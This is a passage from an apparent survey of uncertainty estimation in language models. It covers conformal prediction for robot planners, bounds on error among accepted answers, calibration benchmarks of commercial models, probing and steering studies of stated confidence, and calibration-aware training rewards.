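The rank argument fails if new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. Suppose a developer calibrates a robot in tidy kitchens and then uses it in cluttered ones, where the model gives correct steps lower probabilities. The new scores will tend to rank near the top, so coverage falls below 90% without warning. Hullman and colleagues describe two kinds of remedy. Some methods give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble current conditions, which requires knowing how conditions have changed. Others adjust the cut-off after each observed miss, which requires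 someone to find out the right answers.

Even under stable conditions, coverage depends on which calibration cases the developer drew. The 90% figure is an average over all possible calibration samples, and a developer usually has only one. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that if the cut-off is the m-th smallest of N scores, the true coverage follows a Beta(m, N − m + 1) distribution. With 19 cases and the 18th smallest score as the cut-off, this is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90% but gives a 42% chance that coverage is below 90% and an 8% chance that it is below 80%. With 1,000 cases, Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 88% to 92%.

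Ren and colleagues correct for this by calibrating at a stricter level, chosen so that coverage reaches the target with 99% probability over the draw of their 400 scenarios. By the Beta formula, a 90% target then requires calibration at about 93%. With 19 cases the correction is impossible, because even using the largest score as the threshold leaves a 14% chance of coverage below 90%. The correction requires at least 44 cases.

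Some developers recalibrate as they add labelled cases. A correction for one sample size does not protect the whole series of cut-offs, because each new cut-off is another chance to miss the target. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) constructs prediction sets whose risk stays within the target at every sample size with high probability, and approaches the target as data accumulate.

### When the right option is missing

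A prediction set can only contain options from the list of candidates. If a model leaves the right step off that list in 15% of cases, no cut-off can give 90% coverage. In those cases, KnowNo counts its fifth option, which stands for a step not on the list, as the correct answer. If the prediction set contains this option and others, a person supplies the missing step.

Kadavath and colleagues found that models choose "none of the above" too rarely, but the guarantee still holds. Cases in which that option is correct produce high scores, and if there are many of them, they raise the cut-off and lead to more questions.

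The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes every relevant object. If a camera system fails to report the metal bowl, the language model may be confident for the wrong reason. Ren and colleagues name this assumption, and the assumption that the robot can physically execute its plans, as the main limitation of their work. Calibrating the planner alone does not cover errors in the robot's vision or grip.

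### Errors among unaided actions

People who let a system act alone mainly want to know how often those actions will be wrong, but coverage does not measure this. Suppose a system handles 100 tasks at 90% coverage, and 20 of its prediction sets contain a single option. It acts on those 20 and asks about the other 80. Ten of the 100 sets lack the right option, and all ten could be among the 20 it acts on. In that case, half of its actions would be wrong even though it met its coverage target.

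| Tasks done without help, out of 100 | Error rate among them if all 10 misses fall there |
|---|---|
| 80 | 12.5% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

When there are only two options, such as approving or rejecting a payment, the misses have almost nowhere else to fall. A set that contains both options cannot be wrong, so every miss is either a singleton or an empty set. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the error rate among singletons for this case:

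(α − share of empty sets) / share of singletons.

If α is 10%, no sets are empty and 20% are singletons, the formula gives 50%. With three or more options, larger sets can also miss the correct answer, so the formula gives an upper limit.

A prediction set is empty when no option reaches the threshold. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat empty sets as a separate reason to defer. An empty set suggests a case unlike the calibration data, whereas a set with both options suggests an ambiguous case.

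A developer can estimate the error rate among singletons without new labels by counting the singletons and empty sets in a batch. The estimate is based on an overall miss rate of α, which a single calibration sample only approximates. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues report that earlier papers overlooked this adjustment. They also show that, on one dataset, a simple classifier produced singletons in at most about 40% of cases at any coverage level, so it would have deferred at least about 60%.

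### Bounding the error rate among accepted answers

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates describe, extends conformal prediction from missed options to other kinds of loss. It keeps the average loss below a chosen level, provided that the loss can only shrink as the set grows. The error rate among accepted answers doesn't meet this condition, because accepting more answers can raise or lower it, so controlling it requires a different method.

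Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, present a method in which the model gives a single answer rather than a set of answers. The system accepts the answer if the answer's uncertainty score is below a threshold. To find the threshold, they take labelled questions and count, for each candidate threshold, how many answers the system would accept and how many of those are wrong. They use these counts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, then choose the highest threshold whose bound is within the target.

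Suppose the target error rate is 10% and a threshold accepts 100 calibration answers, of which 4 are wrong. The exact 95% upper bound on the error rate (the Clopper–Pearson bound) is 8.9%, so the threshold passes. Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but looser, gives 16.2%, so the threshold fails. A threshold that accepts only 20 answers fails even if all 20 are right, because the exact bound is still 13.9%. If every candidate threshold fails, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

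A developer who tries many thresholds may find one that passes by luck. The theorem in Dong and Shinnou limits this risk by requiring a list of thresholds fixed in advance and dividing the allowed chance of failure among them. With an allowed chance of 5% and 50 thresholds, the bound for each threshold must hold with 99.9% confidence. The algorithm in their experiments instead scans every score in the calibration data without dividing the allowed chance. They justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their algorithm continues after a failure, so neither the theorem nor the usual justification for fixed-sequence testing covers it. The proof also assumes that cases are independent draws from one distribution, a stronger condition than the exchangeability they state.

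Dong and Shinnou nevertheless got encouraging results when they tested seven models on two question-answering benchmarks, using semantic entropy as the signal and 100 random splits into calibration and test data. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of all questions wrong. With a 5% error target and the exact bound, it answered 66% of the questions, and on average 4.4% of those answers were wrong. But the theorem concerns individual calibration samples, and some splits may have exceeded the target even though the average did not.

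Weak models often could not meet strict targets. For Vicuna-7B, which was wrong on 41% of the questions, no split produced a threshold for the 5% target. For Vicuna-13B, 14 splits did, and its error rate in those splits averaged 5.5%. The average may exceed 5% because a weak model is likely to pass mainly when the calibration sample happens to make it look more accurate than it is.

*I-CALM* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to verbalized confidence. When a model states only a few round figures, there are few thresholds to choose from, because all answers given 95% must be accepted or rejected together. In both methods the error rate is still an average over accepted answers, so neither removes grouping loss.

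### Which decision makers prediction sets suit

A prediction set lists the plausible options without giving their probabilities. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that this format suits someone who wants the best result they can count on with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If they know only the set and its coverage, no rule gives a better guarantee than taking the action whose worst result across the options in the set is best. With sets designed for this purpose, they do as well as someone who knows the full probabilities.

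KnowNo's rule for asking is an example of this. With two options in the set, either action could be an error, so asking has the better worst case whenever a question is less bad than an error. How much less bad doesn't affect the rule, but it is decisive for someone who wants the lowest average loss. With probabilities of 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07, the set at 90% coverage leads to a question. If those probabilities are accurate and an error is only twice as bad as a question, the robot should act, because 0.62 is above the 50% threshold from the previous section.

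A medical example from Kiyani and colleagues shows what else a set leaves out. They assigned a value from 0 to 10 to each combination of condition and response for patients with chest X-rays. Two of the four conditions were these:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

If the prediction set contains both conditions, the worst results of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so a cautious doctor orders more tests, the action with the highest worst result. A doctor who wants the best average result needs the probabilities. If a patient's chance of COVID-19 is 10%, taking no action is worth 9.0 on average and more tests only 4.4. If the chance is 60%, quarantine is best, at 6.8. The set is the same in both cases, so a doctor who sees only the set cannot choose correctly for each patient.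 Hullman and colleagues conclude that there is no single best way for a decision maker who wants the best average result to use a prediction set. Records of how often each condition occurred with each set would help, but they would give only the average probabilities for all patients with that set.

Kiyani and colleagues found this trade-off in experiments on real X-rays. Acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average value, but it meant taking no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. At 98% coverage, their own method brought this below 10% and lowered average value by less than 5%. In a test on film recommendations, it recommended 75% fewer films that users rated 1 or 2 out of 5, but average value fell by 15%. These figures depend on the values assigned to each outcome. For the X-rays, the researchers drew up those values with AI assistance.

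Their method also outperformed the same cautious rule applied to ordinary conformal sets. It uses the values of the outcomes to build the sets, and it gives more coverage to cases where extra coverage loses little value, so some patients get less than the average coverage by design.

The resulting guarantee is an average over all the actions taken. Kiyani and colleagues left open how to give each action its own guarantee, such as one covering only the patients who receive no treatment. For a robot, such a guarantee could cover only the tasks it performs without asking. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) takes up this problem.

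## Benchmark studies of calibration in language models

Conformal prediction can reach its target with a poor confidence signal, but the system then defers more often. The deferral rate depends on how well the signal tracks accuracy, which researchers measure by giving models questions with known answers. In models from 2025 and 2026, verbalized confidence is informative but too high on average. Token probabilities are a poor guide to correctness in many models trained to follow instructions. Agreement among repeated samples has the best record for calibration but takes several times the computation.

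### Overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They preregistered the study, committing to their analysis in advance. Across six question sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. This 9-point gap depends on the mix of question sets, and results vary widely between them.

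| Test | GPT-4o: right | GPT-4o: stated | o3: right | o3: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science quiz (SciQ) | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |

GPT-4o was more confident about the logic puzzles, where it was usually wrong, than about the reading questions, where it was nearly always right. The same puzzles were easy for o3, which was underconfident about them. The puzzle figures come from just 86 questions because Michael and colleagues kept only those that every model answered in a usable form. They also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which removed some cases where a model expressed doubt.

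In another test, the models rated answers that the prompt presented as their own. Just over half of these answers were true, and the rest were deliberate fabrications. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answers an average confidence of 96%, compared with 54% for o3.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real chance is calculated from US life tables. On average, the models were overconfident with a 1-year margin, stating 34.2% when the real chance was 9.6%, and underconfident with a 20-year margin, stating 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

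Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval than ordinary chat models. Their expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models. Memorization may explain part of this difference, since about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed clear signs of recalling exact figures from the life tables. But the two Claude reasoning models showed almost no such signs, and their ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 were still lower than that of any chat model.

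### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions that they keep private, so that the questions cannot end up in training data. The set covers spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability from 0 to 100.

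Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse, but the comparison is unfair to models that are right more often than the guesser. Even the perfectly calibrated model in the first section, which always stated 70%, scored 0.21. The last column gives a fairer baseline, which is the score each model would get by always stating its own average accuracy.

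| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
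| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this measure, two of the five low scorers, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stated somewhat useful confidence levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as a constant confidence level would, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse. Nearly all of its stated confidence levels were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little to do with whether the answer was right.

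The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 answered fewer questions correctly but matched its Brier score and had a lower ECE (0.069 against 0.086), although that difference is within the variation between runs. The difference in ECE was larger between GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting (0.078) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.141), though both were right about 75% of the time.

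Larger models scored better than smaller ones from the same generation. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that more reasoning improves calibration, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, and scores varied by up to 0.016 between runs. All the models in the benchmark are older than the GPT-6 and Claude 5 families.

### Comparing models of different accuracy

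A model can have a lower ECE simply because it makes fewer mistakes. If two models state 100% confidence in every answer, the more accurate one gets the lower ECE, although neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared larger models with smaller ones, and models with their reasoning mode on and off. Larger differences in accuracy went with larger apparent differences in calibration, with a correlation of −0.67.

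Three methods compare the models on more equal terms. The first uses only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second reweights the more accurate model's answers until its share of right answers matches the other model's. The third has both models judge the same pool of answers. Under these methods, the ranking often reversed, in up to 53% of comparisons between large and small models and up to 65% of comparisons between reasoning modes, depending on the method and the confidence signal.

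Reweighting also introduces a bias. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its answers to an accuracy of 60% raises its ECE to 0.30. It then ranks below a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 70%, which has an ECE of 0.10. The reversals therefore show that raw rankings are fragile, but they don't prove that larger models are no better at judging their own answers. Yang and colleagues leave open whether their rankings predict which model is better at abstaining or deferring.

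### Four signals on the same questions

The largest direct comparison of signals is by Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They collected 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They then applied four methods to the same long answers:

- verbalized confidence, which the model states after answering;
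- P(True), read from a True-or-False question about the answer;
- claim-conditioned probability, which multiplies confidence values for all the tokens in the answer, after allowing for alternatives with the same meaning;
- answer consistency, the share of ten sampled responses that reach the same conclusion.

Only answer consistency was well calibrated. The confidence scores that models stated clustered on a few high values, and in the instruction-tuned models they were unrelated to accuracy. P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right, and the product of token confidences approached zero for every long answer.

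Measuring consistency took about ten times the computation of a single answer. The method also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the samples then agree on a wrong answer. Müller and colleagues saw no sign that this was common in their tests, but all their questions had a definite final answer, and samples are harder to group when the answers are open-ended.

The evidence on discrimination is more mixed, and the studies are smaller. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) measured two signals on the same 99 trivia questions. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet, while P(True) had 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Claude Sonnet. Both signals separated correct from incorrect answers very well, and the better signal depended on the model. But DeepSeek got only nine questions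 wrong, so a few different answers could change which signal scored higher.

P(True) did much worse on questions about tables. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that its AUROC was 0.51 to 0.61 in three models, close to chance. For Gemini, P(True) scored 0.507, while verbalized confidence scored 0.812. In small models, verbalized confidence can be the weaker signal. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B stated maximum confidence for nearly every answer, and its verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on token probabilities. P(True) may still be better than the average probability of an answer's tokens. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a True-or-False check of this kind had lower (better) Brier scores in two small models.

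Five samples per question are enough for a moderately good ranking of answers by risk of error. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) asked four models each question five times and used disagreement among the answers to predict errors. The AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. These figures include tasks such as writing a sentence without digits, where a program checked each output against the rule and the AUROC was 0.96. A user who can run that check doesn't need a confidence signal. On multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, the AUROC was only 0.66 and 0.68, respectively.

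*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared sample agreement with the other signals on 50 very hard science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for verbalized confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But verbalized confidence gave the lowest average error rate, 0.30 against 0.44 for agreement, when the system answered its most confident cases first and gradually added the rest. With only 50 questions, none of these differences is reliable. No signal ranks answers best in every setting, so a developer has to test the candidates on their own model and task before paying for extra samples.

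### Training, reasoning and token probabilities

Müller and colleagues also had models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and compared the letter's probability with accuracy. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, worsened calibration in most model families. Many tuned models put almost all the probability on one letter for nearly every question. Mistral's models were an exception.

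Müller and colleagues call it polarization when a model assigns nearly the same probability to all its answers. Recalibration can correct ordinary overconfidence but not polarization, because near-constant probabilities leave no information to recover. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't reliably detect polarization, since it is low whenever those probabilities match the model's accuracy.

Step-by-step reasoning can have a similar effect. If the reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, however doubtful the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust token probabilities measured after reasoning. The effect may vary between models. In tests by Müller and colleagues, gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and showed polarized probabilities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options,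 and their probabilities stayed about as well calibrated as those of the base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they could not test it because the developers have not published their training details.

Reasoning seems to improve the calibration of sample agreement even where it worsens that of token probability. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Token probability had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset when models answered without reasoning, but sample agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16 when they reasoned first. In one model, reasoning raised the ECE of token probability on visual mathematics problems from 0.047 to 0.200.

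Averaging token probabilities over the reasoning text doesn't reliably show whether an answer is right. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that such measures stayed above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, and that their calibration got worse as the reasoning went on. Some systems generate several chains of reasoning and discard those with low token confidence. According to *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), this filter works in large part by selecting shorter chains, which are more often correct. A developer could filter chains by token count instead.

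These results qualify three influential early studies. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models' probabilities for lettered options were well calibrated. That is still true of many base models, but not of most instruction-tuned models that people use. Their P(True) measure now works well in some tests and hardly at all in others. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Michael and colleagues found the same, by a small margin, for GPT-4o and two Llama models. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that verbalized confidence was too high, but that more capable models were less miscalibrated. Both of its findings still hold on average, though the comparisons by Yang and colleagues suggest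 that some of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. In the same study, GPT-4's average AUROC was only 62.7%. The trivia results for DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet show that recent models can do far better, at least on easy questions.

### Which commercial models still expose token probabilities

KnowNo and similar systems read the probability of each lettered option, so they need a model that returns it, and fewer commercial models now do. Google added this feature, often called logprobs, to Gemini models on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, 2025). Users on Google's developer forum later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that it had stopped working for Gemini 3 and 3.1. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and was told that the change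 is intended and covers all 3.x models. Users disagree about whether Gemini 2.5 still returns the probabilities.

OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned token probabilities in tests that users posted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, but apparently only with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models states that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not allow reasoning to be switched off, so these models return no token probabilities if the earlier restriction still applies. On the older models, one user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the list of probabilities came back empty for answers in a fixed machine-readable format, which many automated systems rely on.

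Anthropic lets developers call Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, but this interface ignores requests for token probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

Developers who need the probabilities can run an open-weight model themselves. With a closed model, they can sample ten answers to the multiple-choice question and score each option by its share of the answers. Conformal prediction also works with this score, but the score can take only 11 values, so many options tie, and every step of a robot's plan requires ten calls to the model.

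### Why a threshold fitted on easy cases fails on hard ones

The hard-easy effect arises because confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. Between the 1-year and 20-year margins in LifeEval, the real chance of being right rose by 82 points but stated confidence rose by only 46. Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly overconfidence grows with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy and 1 means that it does not fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored almost exactly 1, GPT-4o 0.60, o3 0.19 and DeepSeek-R1 0.05.

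The simplest explanation is statistical. A noisy estimate only partly follows the true value, so it tends to be too high when the true value is low and too low when the true value is high. Even a model that is perfectly calibrated overall can show this effect. For example, the model in the section on decision theory gave 80% confidence on both routine and unusual questions, so it was underconfident on the routine ones and overconfident on the unusual ones.

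A correction learned from easy cases therefore makes the stated figures for hard cases less accurate. On the 20-year questions, a developer would learn to add about 11.5 points to the stated figure. Adding the same amount on the 1-year questions would raise the average from 34.2% to 45.7%, when the real chance is 9.6%.

Thresholds fail in the same way. Suppose a developer wants at most 10% errors among accepted answers and tests GPT-4o on the SAT reading questions. It gets only 7% of them wrong, so a confidence threshold of 70% looks safe. On the logic puzzles, its stated confidence averages 86%, so more than half of its answers must pass the threshold. Even if every correct answer passes, at least 30% of the accepted answers are wrong.

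A conformal cut-off has the same weakness, because a shift from easy to hard cases breaks exchangeability. Sampling offers only partial protection. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a signal that averages the stated confidence of the samples that agree on an answer. Its ECE was 17.6% on questions like those used to train the calibration method and 30.5% on other kinds. Training reduced these figures to 9.7% and 18.2%, so the error on unfamiliar questions was still almost twice as high. Those questions may also have been harder, so the comparison does not separate the effect of subject from that of difficulty.

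The labelled examples therefore need the same mix of easy and hard cases as the work itself. Choosing only hard examples to be safe would make the threshold too strict. It would then defer many of o3's answers on the reading questions, where the model's stated confidence averages 76% but 98% of its answers are correct.

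## Experiments on the causes of overconfidence and its repair

Recalibration on labelled examples corrects a confidence figure after the model has produced it. Other work changes the model's internal processing, prompt or training to find out why stated confidence departs from accuracy and to reduce the mismatch. The results suggest that models often hold better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. Training can make stated confidence reflect some of this information, but the gains shrink on unfamiliar kinds of question, and few researchers have checked whether a repair improves deferral.

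### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a simple formula, fitted on labelled examples, that predicts something from these activations. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. They used Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions.

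In the Qwen base model, the accuracy probe's output correlated with the real success rate at 0.80. The probe was applied before the model began its answer, and the prompt did not mention confidence.

Each probe gives every activation a weight, and the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the two probes, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this result shows no special link between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence. As a second check, Miao and Ungar found ten directions for each property. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as the 79 degrees for random sets.

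A probe shows only a correlation. To test for a cause, Miao and Ungar used steering, which changes a model's activations while it is running. They averaged the activations under prompts that drew out high confidence, subtracted the average for low confidence on the same questions, and added multiples of the difference as the model stated its confidence. On mathematics questions, Mistral's average stated confidence moved from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%, depending on the sign of the multiple. The difference computed from mathematics questions also changed stated confidence on trivia, moving Llama's average between 6% and 77% but Qwen's only between 53% and 64%.

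Their repair combines the two methods. The probe estimates the chance of success, and a program picks the steering strength that makes the model state roughly that confidence. On new mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These results compare the average of 50 stated confidences with the success rate over 50 attempts, so they don't show how well one stated confidence fits one answer. Miao and Ungar did not test the full repair on other subjects or measure a decision based on it. For deferral, a developer who can read the activations could use the probe's estimate without steering.

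When a single prompt asked for both confidence and a solution, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy went from weakly aligned (a cosine similarity of up to 0.26) to opposed (down to −0.63). Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. But their combined prompt asks for the confidence figure first, so the model states it before writing any reasoning, and something else in the prompt may be the cause.

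*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used steering to find out when a model forms its confidence estimate. Changing the activations right next to the answer changed the confidence the model later stated. This suggests that the model forms the estimate as it answers and retrieves it when asked. Token probabilities did not explain the stated confidence.

### Components that raise stated confidence

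Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They took questions that Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer in the transcript with the correct one, and compared the activations from the two versions just before the model stated its confidence. They focused on cases where the replacement sharply lowered confidence. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the model's preference for high confidence figures (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30).

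Removing less than 1% of the connections eliminated 74% to 79% of this preference. The components that mattered were mainly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for all three question sets.

In a control experiment on Qwen, replacing the model's wrong answer with the correct one lowered the preference for high confidence figures by 8.5 units. Substituting a different wrong answer lowered it by 7.7 units, and an unrelated phrase lowered it by 8.7. These components therefore raise confidence in whatever answer the model has given, whether or not it is true.

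Zhao and colleagues then weakened the effect by subtracting part of the "high confidence" direction from the ten most important components. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. It fell less on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama. The Brier scores on MMLU after the repair were 0.263 and 0.242, about the same as the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% every time. The intervention lowered the models' stated confidence, but that confidence was still little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

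Platt scaling, an ordinary recalibration method that fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to accuracy on labelled examples, had a lower ECE than the best steering result in all four comparisons. For Qwen on questions from Google searches, its ECE was 0.016, compared with 0.103 for steering. The steering experiment is more useful as evidence about the cause of overconfidence than as a repair. Zhao and colleagues did not measure deferral. They also apparently computed and tested each correction on the same question set, so it is unclear whether a correction would work on a different set.

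### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model is also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models the same question and answer, with the answer appearing either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The model then rated how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each MMLU question, regardless of which one the model preferred.

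Averaged over six open-weight models, confidence in "own" answers exceeded confidence in the user's answers by 16 points for P(True), 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for phrases such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points. The gap varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B. Only one of four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them would add up to 100%. The totals were 198% to 315% for "own" answers and 135% to 243% for the user's.

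Flattery of the user would have the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it is correct. The same bias may have contributed to Claude Sonnet 4's overconfidence when Michael and colleagues presented fabricated answers as its own.

The fix is to ask for confidence in a new prompt, with the model's answer placed in the user's message. It needs no training and no access to the model's internals. On MMLU it lowered average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the signal. That result overstates the benefit, because three quarters of the rated options were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence would have reduced ECE. The evidence is more convincing on questions without listed options, where ECE fell by 0.08 to 0.14 on school mathematics problems and by 0.06 to 0.18 on an open-ended version of MMLU.

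The fix therefore works in several domains, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured neither discrimination nor deferral. If it lowers confidence equally for right and wrong answers, a developer could get the same deferral decisions by raising the threshold instead. The two prompts for percentages also differ slightly in wording ("your answer" and "the answer"), which may account for part of the gap.

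Training has a larger effect than the conversation format. In the same study, instruction tuning raised the ECE of token probabilities by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added less than 0.03.

### Rewards for honest probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is p regardless of the confidence the model states, so this reward gives no incentive to state confidence accurately. Declining to answer earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never earns less than abstaining.

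Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the confidence figure, as in the Brier score. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when the stated confidence q equals p, the answer's probability of being right, so stating p gives the highest average reward. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36 and stating 100% gives 0.20. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so giving up accuracy for better calibration doesn't increase the reward.

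A reward for calibration alone would give the model a reason to answer wrongly. It could give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and get a perfect score of 0, while an answer with an honest 60% confidence would average −0.24. The full reward adds 1 point for a right answer, so the absurd answer still earns 0 but the honest one averages 0.36. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score would also reward honest confidence, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The honest 60% answer would then average 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, and the absurd answer would score higher. Damani and colleagues prove that any scoring rule that rewards honest confidence and has a limited penalty avoids this problem if right answers earn enough.

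The researchers took HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from two thirds of the examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on this modified data, then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Test and reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
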